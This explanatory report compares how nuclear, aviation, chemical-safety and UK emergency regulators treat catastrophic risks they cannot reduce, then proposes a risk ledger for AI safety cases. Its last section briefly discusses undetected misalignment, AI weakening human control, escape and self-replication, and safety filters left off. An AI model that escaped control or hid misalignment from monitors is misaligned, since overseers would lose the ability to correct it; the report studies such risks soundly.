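In a later dispute, General Electric estimated that a reactor had a less than one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when needed. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

American law began to require environmental reviews of new plants in 1970, and in December 1971 the AEC proposed rules for how those reviews should cover accidents. It sorted accidents into nine classes. Applicants had to assess Classes 2 to 8 and could skip Class 1, which was trivial. Class 9 covered chains of failures more severe than the design basis. The AEC accepted that the consequences of Class 9 accidents "could be severe" but said the probability was so small that applicants need not discuss them. It cited multiple barriers,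 quality control, testing and cautious design, but gave no calculation. According to Wellock, it judged the probability to be one in 100 million.

The rules never became final, but the AEC and then the NRC followed them for more than eight years. The NRC's *Item A-33* describes the typical result as a two-page summary of why accident risks were low and a one-page consequence table that omitted Class 9. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of the Interior both asked for figures on Class 9.

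The NRC's staff made some exceptions and examined Class 9 accidents, which include meltdowns. They did so for a proposal to build floating nuclear plants, where a molten core might fall into the water. They thought a meltdown was no more likely there than on land, but they examined it because of the possible consequences. The same reasoning would have justified examining Class 9 accidents at every plant near a city.

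### Putting numbers on a core melt

The AEC had meanwhile commissioned a study that would test its judgement. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, which took three years and cost about $4 million, and the NRC published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. To illustrate with made-up figures, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling failed one time in 100, that path would lead to a core melt once in 100,000 years. The team screened thousands of paths and combined the probabilities.

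The total was about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. That is 50 times the one-in-a-million figure officials long had in mind, and 5,000 times the AEC's figure for Class 9, if that term means a core melt, as people in the industry loosely used it. Wellock adds that the main contributors were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the dramatic accidents in the design basis.

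The study's findings on consequences were more favorable to the AEC. It predicted that the most likely core melt would kill nobody, and it estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor per year, the same as the AEC's figure for all Class 9 accidents. The AEC may therefore have greatly underestimated the chance of a meltdown but been roughly right about the chance of the deadliest accidents.

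All of these figures were uncertain. Reviewers commissioned by the NRC reported in 1978 that they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that its error ranges were much too narrow. The NRC partly withdrew its support for the study in early 1979.

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though the containment held. If American plants had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one core melt would have been about one in 40 on the study's figure and one in 200,000 on the AEC's. One accident is too few to establish the true rate, but this one made the AEC's figure very hard to believe.

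The NRC withdrew the Class 9 rules in June 1980, partly because they had barred discussion of the accidents that, according to the *Reactor Safety Study*, dominate the risk. This was the first of four reasons given in the policy statement (sent for publication in Denton (1980), *Request for Transmittal of Statement of Interim Policy*). New environmental reviews had to cover core melts, give about equal attention to probability and consequences, and identify the major uncertainties.

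But the NRC also predicted that the new reviews would reach conclusions similar to those of the old ones, and it refused to treat the change as grounds for reopening past decisions. Two commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, called this "absolutely inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal". Their objection was fair, because the NRC had announced what it expected to find before its staff did the reviews.

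### The wave at Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the mistake was in the design basis. The original 1960s design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a large earthquake further along the same undersea trench could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres onto the site. In 2009, TEPCO raised the design figure to 6.1 metres.

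TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption behind that calculation. They asked outside engineers to study the question and built no new defences while they waited. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres hit the plant, where the ground around the four worst-affected reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. The earthquake had already cut off outside power, and the water disabled most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactor cores melted after this common-cause failure.

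The managers didn't have to believe the higher estimate to act on it. Suppose they had given it a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that if it was right, such a wave would come once in 1,000 years. The chance of such a wave in any given year would then be one in 10,000. According to Nourbakhsh, regulators have in the past treated events more frequent than one in a million per year as credible, and this would have been 100 times that threshold.

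An NRC task force concluded that the choice of design-basis tsunami at Fukushima was too optimistic and did not fully account for the historical record. It also drew a more general lesson, quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform, that plants can face conditions beyond their design basis "through extraordinary circumstances or through limited knowledge of the possibilities". A better estimate of the largest wave would have helped at Fukushima, but operators of other plants will have different gaps in their knowledge.

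### Portable pumps and generators

Regulators responded by requiring equipment that doesn't depend on predicting the accident. A portable generator is useful whether a flood, an earthquake or something unforeseen has knocked out the fixed ones. *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (SSG-88), a 2024 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces its requirements for such equipment to Fukushima. New plants must have connections that let staff use portable equipment to restore electrical power, remove heat from the containment and keep used fuel under water.

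Designers must also consider natural hazards worse than those in the design basis. When nobody can estimate the frequency of such a flood with confidence, the IAEA tells designers to add a margin to the design flood instead of assigning a probability to a larger one. They then have to show that the plant could cope. If the batteries last eight hours, for example, staff must be able to fetch and connect a generator in clearly less time, perhaps with the roads blocked and several reactors in trouble at once, and operators have to rehearse doing so.

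The NRC ordered American plants to prepare similar measures in 2012 and made the order a permanent rule in 2019. The rule requires plants to protect the portable equipment only against floods and earthquakes as large as those in the design basis, even though the equipment is meant for events beyond it. Two of the five commissioners objected. The NRC chose to deal with newer and higher hazard estimates plant by plant.

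Portable equipment also takes time to set up. It might have saved the reactors at Fukushima, where the cores took hours or days to melt, but it would not help in an accident that destroyed the containment within minutes.

### Practical elimination

European regulators had already developed a different approach for accidents that fast, called "practical elimination". *The “practical elimination” approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020), from France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, describes it. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators wanted new reactors to limit the consequences even of a core melt. Nobody could find a realistic way to do this for some core melts, so regulators asked designers to eliminate them. They added "practically" because strict elimination can be proved only for something physically impossible. The term first appeared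 in 1993, in safety objectives for future reactors.

IRSN applies practical elimination to severe accidents that could cause a large early release of radioactivity, where it "appears impossible to define realistic and demonstrable provisions" to limit the consequences. An early release leaves too little time to protect people nearby. The designer therefore has to prove more when an accident cannot be mitigated. Under the Class 9 rules, applicants did not have to prove anything about the worst accidents.

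The IAEA's guide divides accidents roughly as follows:

| Kind of accident | Example | What the designer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis accident | A cooling pipe breaks and the emergency pumps work | Keep harm outside the plant minor or nil |
| Design extension condition | Safety systems fail and the core melts | Keep the containment intact, so that people nearby need only limited protection |
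| Practically eliminated accident | The reactor vessel bursts | Show that it is physically impossible, or extremely unlikely with a high level of confidence |

The middle row contains accidents that were once beyond the design basis. Designers can't dismiss them as too rare. The IAEA says a low probability of core damage is no reason to stop looking for ways to protect the containment.

The designer searches for the bottom row's accidents in two ways. One is to list everything that could break or bypass the containment, such as a hydrogen explosion, and look for possible causes. The other is to go through each sequence that could end in a severe accident and check whether the containment would survive. The designer sorts the results into a few groups and may not drop any accident for being improbable. Each group needs its own demonstration because the physics differs so much between groups.

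### Impossible, or only very unlikely

The IAEA prefers a demonstration that the accident is physically impossible. For example, boron absorbs neutrons, so water without it could cause a sudden surge of power if it entered the core. If the tanks connected to the reactor are too small to hold enough of this water, the surge can't happen. The demonstration must not rely on a valve closing or an operator reacting, since either could fail.

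Few accidents can be ruled out like this. For the others, the designer must show "with a high level of confidence" that the accident is extremely unlikely. (Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it argues that its models are very unlikely to be pervasively misaligned.) For instance, if a core melts while the reactor is still at high pressure, molten fuel could spray into the containment and overheat it. At the French reactor Flamanville 3, operators can open dedicated valves to release the pressure first. The designer has to show that the valves are reliable, that the operators would get clear information in time, and that neither an earlier maintenance error nor a severe external hazard would make the plan fail.

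Probability calculations can support a claim that an accident has been eliminated, but they aren't enough on their own. IRSN rejects any general probability cut-off for such claims, and the IAEA says that designers who meet a numerical target must still add further reasonable protections.

The lack of a cut-off leaves room for disagreement. In 2017, Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski noted in *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases* that regulators had no agreed target. They cited an earlier IAEA report that considered it achievable to keep large or early releases below one per million reactor-years, but they thought this rate might be too high to call such releases "eliminated". If 400 reactors each ran for 50 years at that rate, the chance of at least one such release would be about 2%. The 2024 guide adds much more detail about method but still sets no numerical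 cut-off.

Nuclear safety guards against the problem that Collman and colleagues saw in AI frameworks, where many small risks can each pass when assessed separately. If a designer or regulator has a target for large releases, the designer must add up the contributions of all practically eliminated accidents and compare the sum with the target.

IRSN acknowledges that the consequences of a practically eliminated accident are not studied in detail and are not part of the formal safety demonstration. The plan therefore doesn't cover limiting those consequences, and the risk estimate includes an argument about the accident's probability but no full account of the harm it would do. The IAEA still insists that the authorities prepare for emergencies.

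IRSN also makes an awkward exception to its own rule. Used fuel can melt in its storage pool if the water is lost. Designers could in principle limit the release, for example by putting the pool inside the containment, but French plants have it outside. French regulators have accepted this because such an accident would develop slowly and staff could probably intervene. These plants therefore need practical elimination because of a design choice. The decision may be reasonable, but it shows that a method meant for accidents that cannot be mitigated can also be applied to one that a different design could mitigate.

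IRSN guards against this by making every such agreement temporary. The designer and the regulator should discuss these accidents from the earliest design stage. Their conclusions hold only for current knowledge and technology, and the two parties can revisit those conclusions in later safety reviews.

### A vessel that must not burst

The hardest case is the reactor pressure vessel, the large steel container that holds the core. The water inside is at 50 to 100 times the pressure of a car tyre. Emergency pumps can replace the water lost if a pipe connected to the vessel breaks, but if the vessel itself bursts, nothing is left to hold water around the core. The burst could also send a pressure wave or a piece of steel through the containment. The IAEA accepts that the plant's other defences would not be effective, so the safety argument depends entirely on preventing the burst.

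That argument begins with manufacturing, where the manufacturer chooses a suitable steel and makes the vessel as free of defects as it can. Since no large piece of steel is perfect, engineers also have to show that the vessel can tolerate cracks that inspectors might miss, and understand how those cracks would grow.

They must show this for the most demanding conditions the vessel could face. One of these is thermal shock, when emergency pumps send cold water against hot steel that is still under pressure. Radiation from the core makes the steel more brittle over the years, so a crack that was harmless in a new vessel could be dangerous in an old one. The operator has to limit these stresses, monitor continuously for leaks and inspect the vessel for as long as the plant runs.

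Engineers can estimate the probability that a vessel will burst by calculating how cracks of different sizes would behave in steel of varying toughness. The IAEA treats this estimate as a supplement to the other evidence. It also warns against relying only on fault trees or on the record of past bursts. A fault tree works well for a cooling system, whose pumps and valves fail often enough to have known failure rates, but a vessel is a single part that almost never fails.

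Some countries call the result "incredibility of failure", and IRSN calls the vessel "non ruptible". These names are too strong, because the IAEA's demonstration shows only that a burst is extremely unlikely.

The *Reactor Safety Study* considered a burst reactor vessel and concluded, from experience with pressure vessels, that one was too unlikely to add to the overall risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that risk studies treat vessels as fail-proof even though embrittlement forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. "Fail-proof" overstates the *Reactor Safety Study*'s conclusion, but the criticism would be fair of a later study that copied that conclusion without checking the condition of the vessel it was assessing.

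### Can anyone know that?

John Downer, who studies how experts make claims about technology, doubts that anyone can know a reactor is as safe as these arguments require. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2021) examine the NRC's contested approval of the AP1000 reactor. They argue that reactor safety assessments have a very different basis from most engineering knowledge, and that the public and policymakers therefore misunderstand how much authority the assessments have.

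Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so they soon learn whether a type of aircraft is as safe as its designers predicted. Operating experience with reactors builds up much more slowly. If reactor vessels had run for 20,000 reactor-years (roughly the world's total so far for all power reactors) without a burst, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one burst in 6,700 reactor-years. To show from experience alone, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in ten million, 400 reactors would have to run for about 75,000 years without a burst.

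*Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) describes how such assessments can remain credible even after a disaster. Defenders can say that other countries' plants are different, that somebody broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the problem. Each of these may be true. But if every accident can be explained without faulting the assessment method, no accident can count as evidence against it.

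The regulators agree that nobody can verify such low probabilities by counting failures. An NRC study of severe accidents advises caution about any estimated core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per year, because analysts may not have considered every event. The IAEA and IRSN therefore do not accept a safety case that rests on a probability alone, and they ask for other kinds of evidence that inspectors can check now.

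*The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases*, by a British advisory group, develops this reply furthest. It recommends a safety case with several "legs", each a conceptually different argument that the vessel will not burst. One leg might rest on the quality of manufacture, another on calculations of how cracks grow, and another on inspections during use, so that a mistake in one would not invalidate the others. When ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, assessed the proposed UK HPR1000 reactor, it examined the evidence for each component whose failure the design treated as almost unthinkable, including how large a defect each could tolerate.

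This is a good answer to the complaint that the figures can't be verified, but it doesn't fully answer Downer. "Extremely unlikely" is still a claim about how often something happens, and nobody can calculate how much confidence three seemingly sound arguments justify together. The arguments may also share a flaw. For example, if engineers misjudge how fast the steel becomes brittle, they may both underestimate crack growth and inspect too rarely.

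Even so, the case that a reactor vessel will not burst is much stronger than the AEC's case for ignoring Class 9 accidents was. The AEC cited its general precautions and declared the probability small, whereas the engineers responsible for a vessel have to say how it could burst, what they have done to prevent that, and which measurements would show that they were wrong. The Yankee Rowe plant closed because of concern about the steel in its vessel, although the vessel never burst.

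## How do aviation, chemical safety and civil emergency planning treat them?

Aviation, chemical safety and civil emergency planning differ in how they treat events they could not stop. Aircraft designers must show that each catastrophic failure is almost impossible, except for a few parts whose failure rate nobody can calculate. American chemical plants must work out how far a very bad release would spread, whether or not they could control it. British emergency planners prepare for severe events, but not for the most extreme ones.

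### One in a billion flight hours

In aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Designers of large airliners must show that every such failure is "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), a training company, reprints European guidance that sets the limit at an average probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure as a share of a larger allowance. The objective is for an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of the allowance.

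The total therefore depends on the number of failure conditions. With 300, all at the limit, systems would cause three times as many accidents as the objective allows. Even 100 at the limit would be too many for comfort. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year each over 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. Any one failure at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening in that fleet, but all 100 together would cause about nine accidents.

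Designers can't rely on the calculation alone. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a single failure should not prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The European version adds that designers should assume such a failure "regardless of its probability". They must also consider further failures on the same flight, and can leave out a combination only if they show it is extremely improbable. The FAA replaced its guidance in 2024 with *System Design and Analysis*.

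Backup systems offer less protection than their individual failure rates suggest if a single event can disable them all. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems to move its flight controls, and each fails once in 10,000 flight hours. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours, a thousand times less often than the limit of once in a billion. In July 1989, a disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the pieces disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines, but more than 100 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing at Sioux City.

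### Parts without a failure rate

The discs that hold a jet engine's blades are hard to fit into this scheme. If one breaks at full speed, the engine casing may not stop the pieces, so the aircraft may not survive. Discs also break too rarely to measure a reliable failure rate, a problem nuclear engineers also have with reactor pressure vessels.

In its engine safety rule, 14 CFR 33.75, the FAA sets numerical limits for some engine failures but accepts that the failure of certain single parts "cannot be sensibly estimated in numerical terms". For these parts, the manufacturer may instead meet prescribed standards for materials, the strength of spinning parts, and parts with a limited life. A disc, for example, has a maximum number of flights, after which the airline must scrap it even if nobody can find a crack. The manufacturer must also control how workers make the disc and how mechanics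 inspect and repair it.

The manufacturer must state in its safety analysis where it has relied on these standards instead of a number. When the FAA drafted the present rule, Rolls-Royce pointed out that the European equivalent required manufacturers to identify clearly every part whose failure could be hazardous. The FAA agreed and changed its text to match (Federal Register, 2007). A parallel American rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives propeller blades as another example of parts with no meaningful failure rate.

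The FAA makes a similar exception for the aircraft as a whole. *AC 25.901-1* explicitly lists three events whose effects need not meet the probability limits: an engine rotor that bursts out of its casing, a rupture or burn-through of the casing, and the release of propeller debris. The FAA leaves these events out of the estimate, but designers still have to limit the damage, for instance by keeping vital lines out of the likely path of the pieces.

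The standards don't guarantee that a part will hold. Investigators traced the Iowa accident to a crack that had grown from a flaw in the disc's titanium and that the airline's inspectors had missed. Still, the overall record is very good. The disaster sociologist Lee Clarke told Grist (2010) that big airlines were "just incredibly safe" and partly credited a system that lets pilots report dangers anonymously without fear of punishment. The record is evidence for the whole system of design, inspection and reporting, so we can't tell from it how much of the safety comes from the one-in-a-billion target.

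### The worst release on a still day

American plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency. Under 40 CFR 68.25, the plan must include a worst-case release scenario. For a toxic gas, the operator must assume that the largest amount held in any one tank or pipe all escapes over ten minutes. If a water-treatment plant's largest tank holds 1,000 kilograms of chlorine, the operator must model a leak of 100 kilograms a minute.

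The operator then calculates how far the gas would travel before it became too dilute to cause serious short-term harm. The EPA fixes most of the conditions, including a wind at walking pace and very stable air, which keep the gas concentrated. The operator must normally also assume the highest temperature of the past three years. Such stable air usually occurs on clear nights, while record temperatures occur in the afternoon, so the two would hardly ever coincide. Finally, the operator draws a circle with the calculated distance as its radius, estimates how many people live inside it, and notes any schools, hospitals and prisons.

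The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of safeguard. Passive mitigation, such as a dike around a tank or a blast wall, works without human, mechanical or other energy input. Active mitigation, such as an alarm or a shut-off system, needs at least one of these inputs. In the worst-case analysis, the operator may count a passive safeguard if it would survive the event that caused the release, but must ignore every active one.

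The rules sort plants into three levels. Operators of plants above the lowest level must also model at least one alternative release, which has to be more likely than the worst case:

| | Worst-case release | Alternative release |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Everything in the largest tank or pipe | Whatever the chosen accident would release |
| Cause | None needed | Optional; for example, a split hose or an overfilled tank |
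| Weather | Slow wind and very stable air | Typical for the site |
| Passive safeguards | Count if they would survive | Count if they would survive |
| Active safeguards | Ignored | Count if they would survive |

The difference matters to plants that depend on active safeguards. In *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios*, the EPA responds to the operator of a wastewater plant with a scrubber, a device that removes chlorine from the air. The operator said the scrubber was designed to stop any dangerous release from leaving the site. The EPA allowed the operator to count the scrubber in the alternative release scenario but not in the worst case. Neighbours can compare the distances for the two scenarios to see how much they depend on the scrubber.

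The operator doesn't have to explain how the worst case could happen, as the EPA confirms in *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario*. This prevents a common omission, because nobody can drop the scenario by saying they can't think of a cause. It also means the plan gives no probability for the release.

The plant doesn't have to show that it could stop its worst case either. The worst-case analysis mainly determines how much prevention work the law requires. If the gas wouldn't reach any member of the public and the plant has had no accident with serious effects outside its fence for five years, it falls into the lowest level, which carries the lightest duties. Otherwise it must run a fuller prevention programme and take a larger part in emergency planning.

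Accidents worse than the EPA's "worst case" are possible. An explosion or earthquake might break two tanks at once, but the operator only has to consider one. The EPA does not let operators count scrubbers, because they might not work, but it does let them count written procedures that limit how much a tank holds. If a plant has a rule that workers never fill its tank more than halfway, the operator can model a half-full tank, although a worker might break that rule on the day of the accident.

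### Who may read the results

The EPA wanted the public to see these plans because informed neighbours might press a plant to become safer, so it designed the forms to be published on the internet. The FBI and others objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the American plants where an attack would do the most harm. In 1999 Congress restricted access for a year and ordered the government to weigh the danger of terrorism against the safety benefit of public access.

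The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) reports the government's finding that posting some of the results online would increase the risk of an attack, but that letting the public see them would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. The evidence for the benefit came from a different programme, under which factories publish their routine toxic emissions. Factories that the press had named among the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than others did. Some commenters objected that ordinary pollution is a poor guide to hypothetical accidents, and that the government had not quantified either the risk or the benefit.

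EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) sets out the government's compromise. Anyone could visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms and see the results for up to ten plants a month, as well as those for every plant that might affect the area where they lived or worked. They could also enter an address in an online system to learn whether it might be within reach of a worst case, but the system would not name the plant. According to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors still have to show photo identification, and they may take notes but not copies.

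The compromise lets determined neighbours see the results but probably keeps most people from doing so. The EPA's case for publishing them relied on press coverage and public pressure, and both are weaker when a reader has to make an appointment and copy figures by hand. The restriction does at least limit only who may read the analysis. Operators must still calculate the worst case in full, even though an attacker could use the result.

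The programme may soon become less demanding. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cut back parts of its 2024 expansion, including requirements to analyse safer technology. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's note *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

### The reasonable worst case

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious risks over the next two to five years. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is meant to be severe but plausible. They leave out more extreme versions that they consider highly unlikely. Government departments and local emergency planners then use the scenario to decide what they need.

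Planners have to choose how severe an emergency to prepare for, because their resources are limited. But the more extreme scenarios they leave out may account for most of the harm. Suppose that, of every ten pandemics, nine would kill 50,000 people each and one would kill five million. If planners exclude the largest as too extreme, they leave out more than 90% of the expected deaths.

In practice the method failed in a different way. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024), examined how well the country had prepared. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, summarises the report's five criticisms of the risk assessment. Officials had relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and had planned to deal with the effects of a disease more than to prevent its spread. They had not adequately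 considered how one emergency could set off others, or appreciated long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people. They had also not connected the assessment closely enough to a strategy for dealing with the risks.

The planners had already assumed a severe influenza pandemic. A more extreme version would not have fixed these problems, because they had let one disease stand for all the others. The scenario may also have drawn attention away from prevention, since planners who start from a country full of sick people will think about hospital beds before testing and quarantine. Neglecting prevention is especially dangerous when people can prevent an event but can't reverse it.

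The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range for each kind of risk, and consider how to prevent the emergency. It also called for people from outside the civil service to challenge the government's evidence and plans.

In its response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that officials should not plan around one scenario in isolation, and said its guidance already required departments to consider several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as "the appropriate benchmark" for building general capabilities useful in many emergencies. This is defensible for equipment such as ambulances, which are useful in a flood or an epidemic, but it doesn't help with extreme versions of these emergencies, for which the general capabilities may be far too small.

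Before the Inquiry reported, officials had begun to update the assessment several times a year, and in 2023 they published a more detailed public version and added an analysis of linked risks. The government also promised to state the assumptions behind its scenarios more clearly during 2025. By 2026 it intended to try out a method for assessing how prepared the country is for a risk instead of how likely the risk is. That could help with events whose probability nobody can estimate, because planners could consider what to do without one.

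### Fantasy documents

A plan can also cover a disaster and still be no help against it. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". They have no chance of working, but they reassure the public and the organisations that write them that somebody is in control. The idea came from Valdez, Alaska, where Clarke found a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill, according to *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay Clarke wrote for the University of Chicago Press.

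Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, had a plan for oil spills near Valdez. The largest spill it described was 200,000 barrels. State regulators had insisted on including this scenario, and Alyeska called such a spill "highly unlikely" in the plan. On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there and lost about 260,000 barrels, fairly close to the size in the plan.

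Alyeska's plan was much less accurate about the response. Clarke shows in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* that Alyeska assumed low waves, good visibility, perfect communication and a wind of only five knots, lighter than in its scenario for a 4,000-barrel spill. The plan expected equipment to contain and skim the oil to arrive within five hours. It also expected crews to recover half of the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore, with only 5% remaining in the environment.

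On the night of the accident, the barge meant to carry the floating barriers had been unloaded, and reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. Alyeska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour made it too dangerous for boats or aircraft to reach the ship. Some people believed a faster response could have contained the oil while the sea was still calm, but Clarke doubts that any number of barriers would have been enough.

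Little experience supported the plan's figures. In 2010 Clarke proposed a modest standard for success, recovering 20% of the oil, and wrote that nobody had ever achieved it on open water. Alyeska's planners had promised 65%. Clarke believes they applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water to a large spill. If crews could recover only 10%, they would have left 90% of the oil behind, more than two and a half times the 35% implied by the plan.

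The EPA's rule and Alyeska's plan both assume light winds. Light wind is bad for people near a gas leak, since the gas stays concentrated, but it helps a crew trying to contain oil. The EPA therefore chose unfavourable weather for chemical plants, while Alyeska chose favourable weather for its own plan.

Clarke agrees that profit mattered but thinks greed alone is too simple an explanation, because the state's regulators had approved the plan and the Coast Guard had reduced its monitoring of ships. Clarke told Grist about a man who came up after a conference talk on fantasy documents and quietly said that "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it." This is one anecdote about an unnamed person, but it describes a real difficulty. If regulators demand a plan for something nobody can control, a company that wants approval has a reason to invent one.

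Clarke would prefer an open discussion in which the public might accept the risk or charge the industry more for taking it. That discussion requires regulators to accept "we could not stop this" as an answer from a company. The public learns more from that answer than from a plan like Alyeska's, whose 248 pages were mostly maps and lists of equipment.

### What each method shows and hides

| Method | What it makes visible | What it hides |
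|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-billion target | How each known failure compares with a limit | Failures nobody has listed, and common causes nobody has noticed |
| Prescribed standards for single parts | Which parts have no meaningful failure rate | How often those parts will fail |
| Worst-case release | How far the harm could reach without active safeguards | How likely the release is, and what happens if several tanks fail together |
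| Reasonable worst case | What responders would need in a severe emergency | More extreme versions, and other kinds of emergency if planners rely on one scenario |

An aircraft designer estimates how likely a catastrophe is but not how many people would die in each one, while a chemical operator estimates how many people live within reach of a worst-case release but not how likely it is. Calculating expected harm requires both the probability and the number of people harmed, and for the rarest events the probability is usually harder to estimate.

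The rule for engine parts handles that difficulty most honestly. A manufacturer that can't calculate a failure rate for a part must say so in the safety analysis and still follow strict standards. This tells readers that the other figures leave out the risk of that part breaking, though not how large the risk is.

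## How could an AI safety case account for risk it cannot reduce?

A developer can account for a risk it cannot reduce by including it in the total risk estimate with every other risk. This does not make an unrecoverable scenario less likely, but it lets the people deciding about the model see the risk. The developer lists its scenarios, including those with no mitigation, and estimates the risk from each before and after mitigation. It then adds a catch-all term for unlisted scenarios, compares the total with a limit it has already stated, and names whoever accepts the remaining risk.

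Safety engineers know the parts of this procedure well, but AI developers have no agreed version to follow because general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026).

### Writing the list

Engineers record dangers in a hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a way to track the hazards an organisation must mitigate. An unrecoverable scenario also needs an entry, even if the entry must state that no mitigation exists.

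AI companies tend to assess risks in an order that can leave out the ones they cannot reduce. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, its members first test whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they apply mitigations and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. If a scenario has no capability threshold, they never make that judgement. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no threshold for escape and self-replication. A developer can avoid this problem by listing scenarios before it considers mitigations.

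Some scenarios have no obvious starting event. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a technique for finding hazards that build up through ordinary variation in how people work, without any distinct failure. This technique is probably better for finding a gradual loss of control than asking what might break.

### Before and after mitigation

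Analysts usually estimate the risk before mitigation by breaking a scenario into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to model how much their safeguards reduce that risk. They use test data on how much effort it takes to get round a safeguard, and experts' estimates of how many attackers would make that effort. They can then vary the inputs to see which ones affect the result most.

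*Belief at Risk* (2026) calculates the effect of a safeguard as 1 minus the ratio of incidents after it to incidents before it. If a filter cuts successful requests for dangerous information from 100 a month to 5, it removes 95% of the risk. The formula works for incidents that happen often enough to count, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, it divides zero by zero.

The developer then has to ask experts, who may disagree. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), researchers showed participants five scenarios in which AI might weaken human control. The median rating for four of them was "realistic" or "very realistic", but participants disagreed about which carried the most risk. A developer should therefore report the spread of its experts' estimates as well as the median.

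Even a well-measured safeguard reduces risk only while it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on some of its traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Suppose the risk from misuse is 4% without filters and 0.2% with them, a 95% reduction. If the filters fail to run on 5% of the traffic, and that traffic is as dangerous as the rest, the residual risk is 0.39%, nearly double what a developer would estimate by assuming the filters always ran.

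### How big is the catch-all term?

Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, so they may create a false sense of safety. A developer can acknowledge these risks with a catch-all term, but it still has to justify the term's size. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, finds it unsatisfying that Anthropic's "low" rating rests mainly on having looked hard for other pathways.

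Safety teams might be able to estimate how many scenarios they have missed by using a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Ecologists mark one catch and count how many marked fish turn up in the next. Similarly, two teams could list scenarios separately and count how many appear on both lists. If one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, since people who read the same papers tend to miss the same things. The missing scenarios could also be much more dangerous than the listed ones, so the catch-all term needs a wide range.

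### A worked ledger

Suppose a developer has set a limit of 0.5% on the yearly risk of catastrophe from one model. All the figures in this ledger are invented:

| Scenario | Mitigation | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Refusal training, filters and account bans | 4% | 0.2% |
| Theft of the weights by a state | None that would stop it | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Undetected misalignment | Tests, monitoring and limited access | 3% | 0.25% |
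| Unlisted scenarios | None designed for them | 0.1–0.5% | 0.1–0.5% |
| **Total** | | **7.2–7.6%** | **0.65–1.05%** |

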